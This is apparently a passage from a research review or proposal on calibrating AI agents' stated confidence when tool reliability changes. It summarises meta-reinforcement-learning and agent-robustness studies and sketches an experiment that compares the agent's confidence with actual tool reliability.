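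In the closest experiment to the proposal, *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on a bandit task with two options. The payoff rates changed slowly in some 100-choice episodes and quickly in others, and the network had to infer from its rewards which kind of episode it was in. They then froze the network's parameters and tested it on new episodes, where it lost less reward than several standard methods, including a learner with the best single learning rate.

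They also estimated the learning rate implied by the network's choices and found it was higher in volatile episodes, as Piray and Daw's formula requires. The people in the urn experiments adjusted too little to the rate of change, even when the rate was shown on the screen. The network had to infer the rate and still adjusted to it, but the experiment does not show that it adjusted by the right amount. The test used the same slow and fast rates as training, and the network never stated how confident it was.

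Recent work with language-model agents varies the environment in training but measures success instead of confidence. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) altered command-line tasks so that a previously successful strategy failed, although the tasks remained solvable. Performance dropped substantially, and agents that did well on the original tasks did not reliably adapt well. Training on altered tasks helped. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained agents with randomly varied tool faults, which modestly reduced failures after temporary tool errors, from 808 to 702. Most of the remaining failures were wrong calls, typically repeat calls to the same tool with slightly different inputs.

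Unreliable training environments also make learning harder. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tool calls fail at random while training a small model. The model coped with failure rates up to 5%, but at 10% training became slower and less stable. The model completed too few tasks to earn the rewards it needed to learn from. A developer might therefore have to start with reliable tools and add faults later. The tests after training used tools that never failed, so they do not show whether the training prepared the model for faults.

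No published experiment appears to train an agent's stated confidence across environments that change at different rates. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may carry over to new tasks partly because the model's success rate rises during training, so its confidence has to keep adjusting to match. But training makes those adjustments by changing the model's parameters, which usually stay fixed after release, so the agent would have to learn to adjust its confidence from what it observes during a run.

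A suitable experiment could use Hathidara's reward to train an agent with a tool whose reliability is between 50% and 95%. The reliability would stay constant in some runs, change once in others, and change every few calls in the rest. Researchers would then test the agent at rates of change not used in training. They would compare its confidence with the tool's actual reliability after each call, because overconfidence and underconfidence could cancel out in an average over all runs.

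The agent should also have to predict outcomes better than a simple program that counts how many of the last 20 calls worked. If it can't, the developer would be better off using the program. Neither the agent nor the program would detect failures that look like successes, so the developer would still need the random checks used for adjusting a threshold after deployment.
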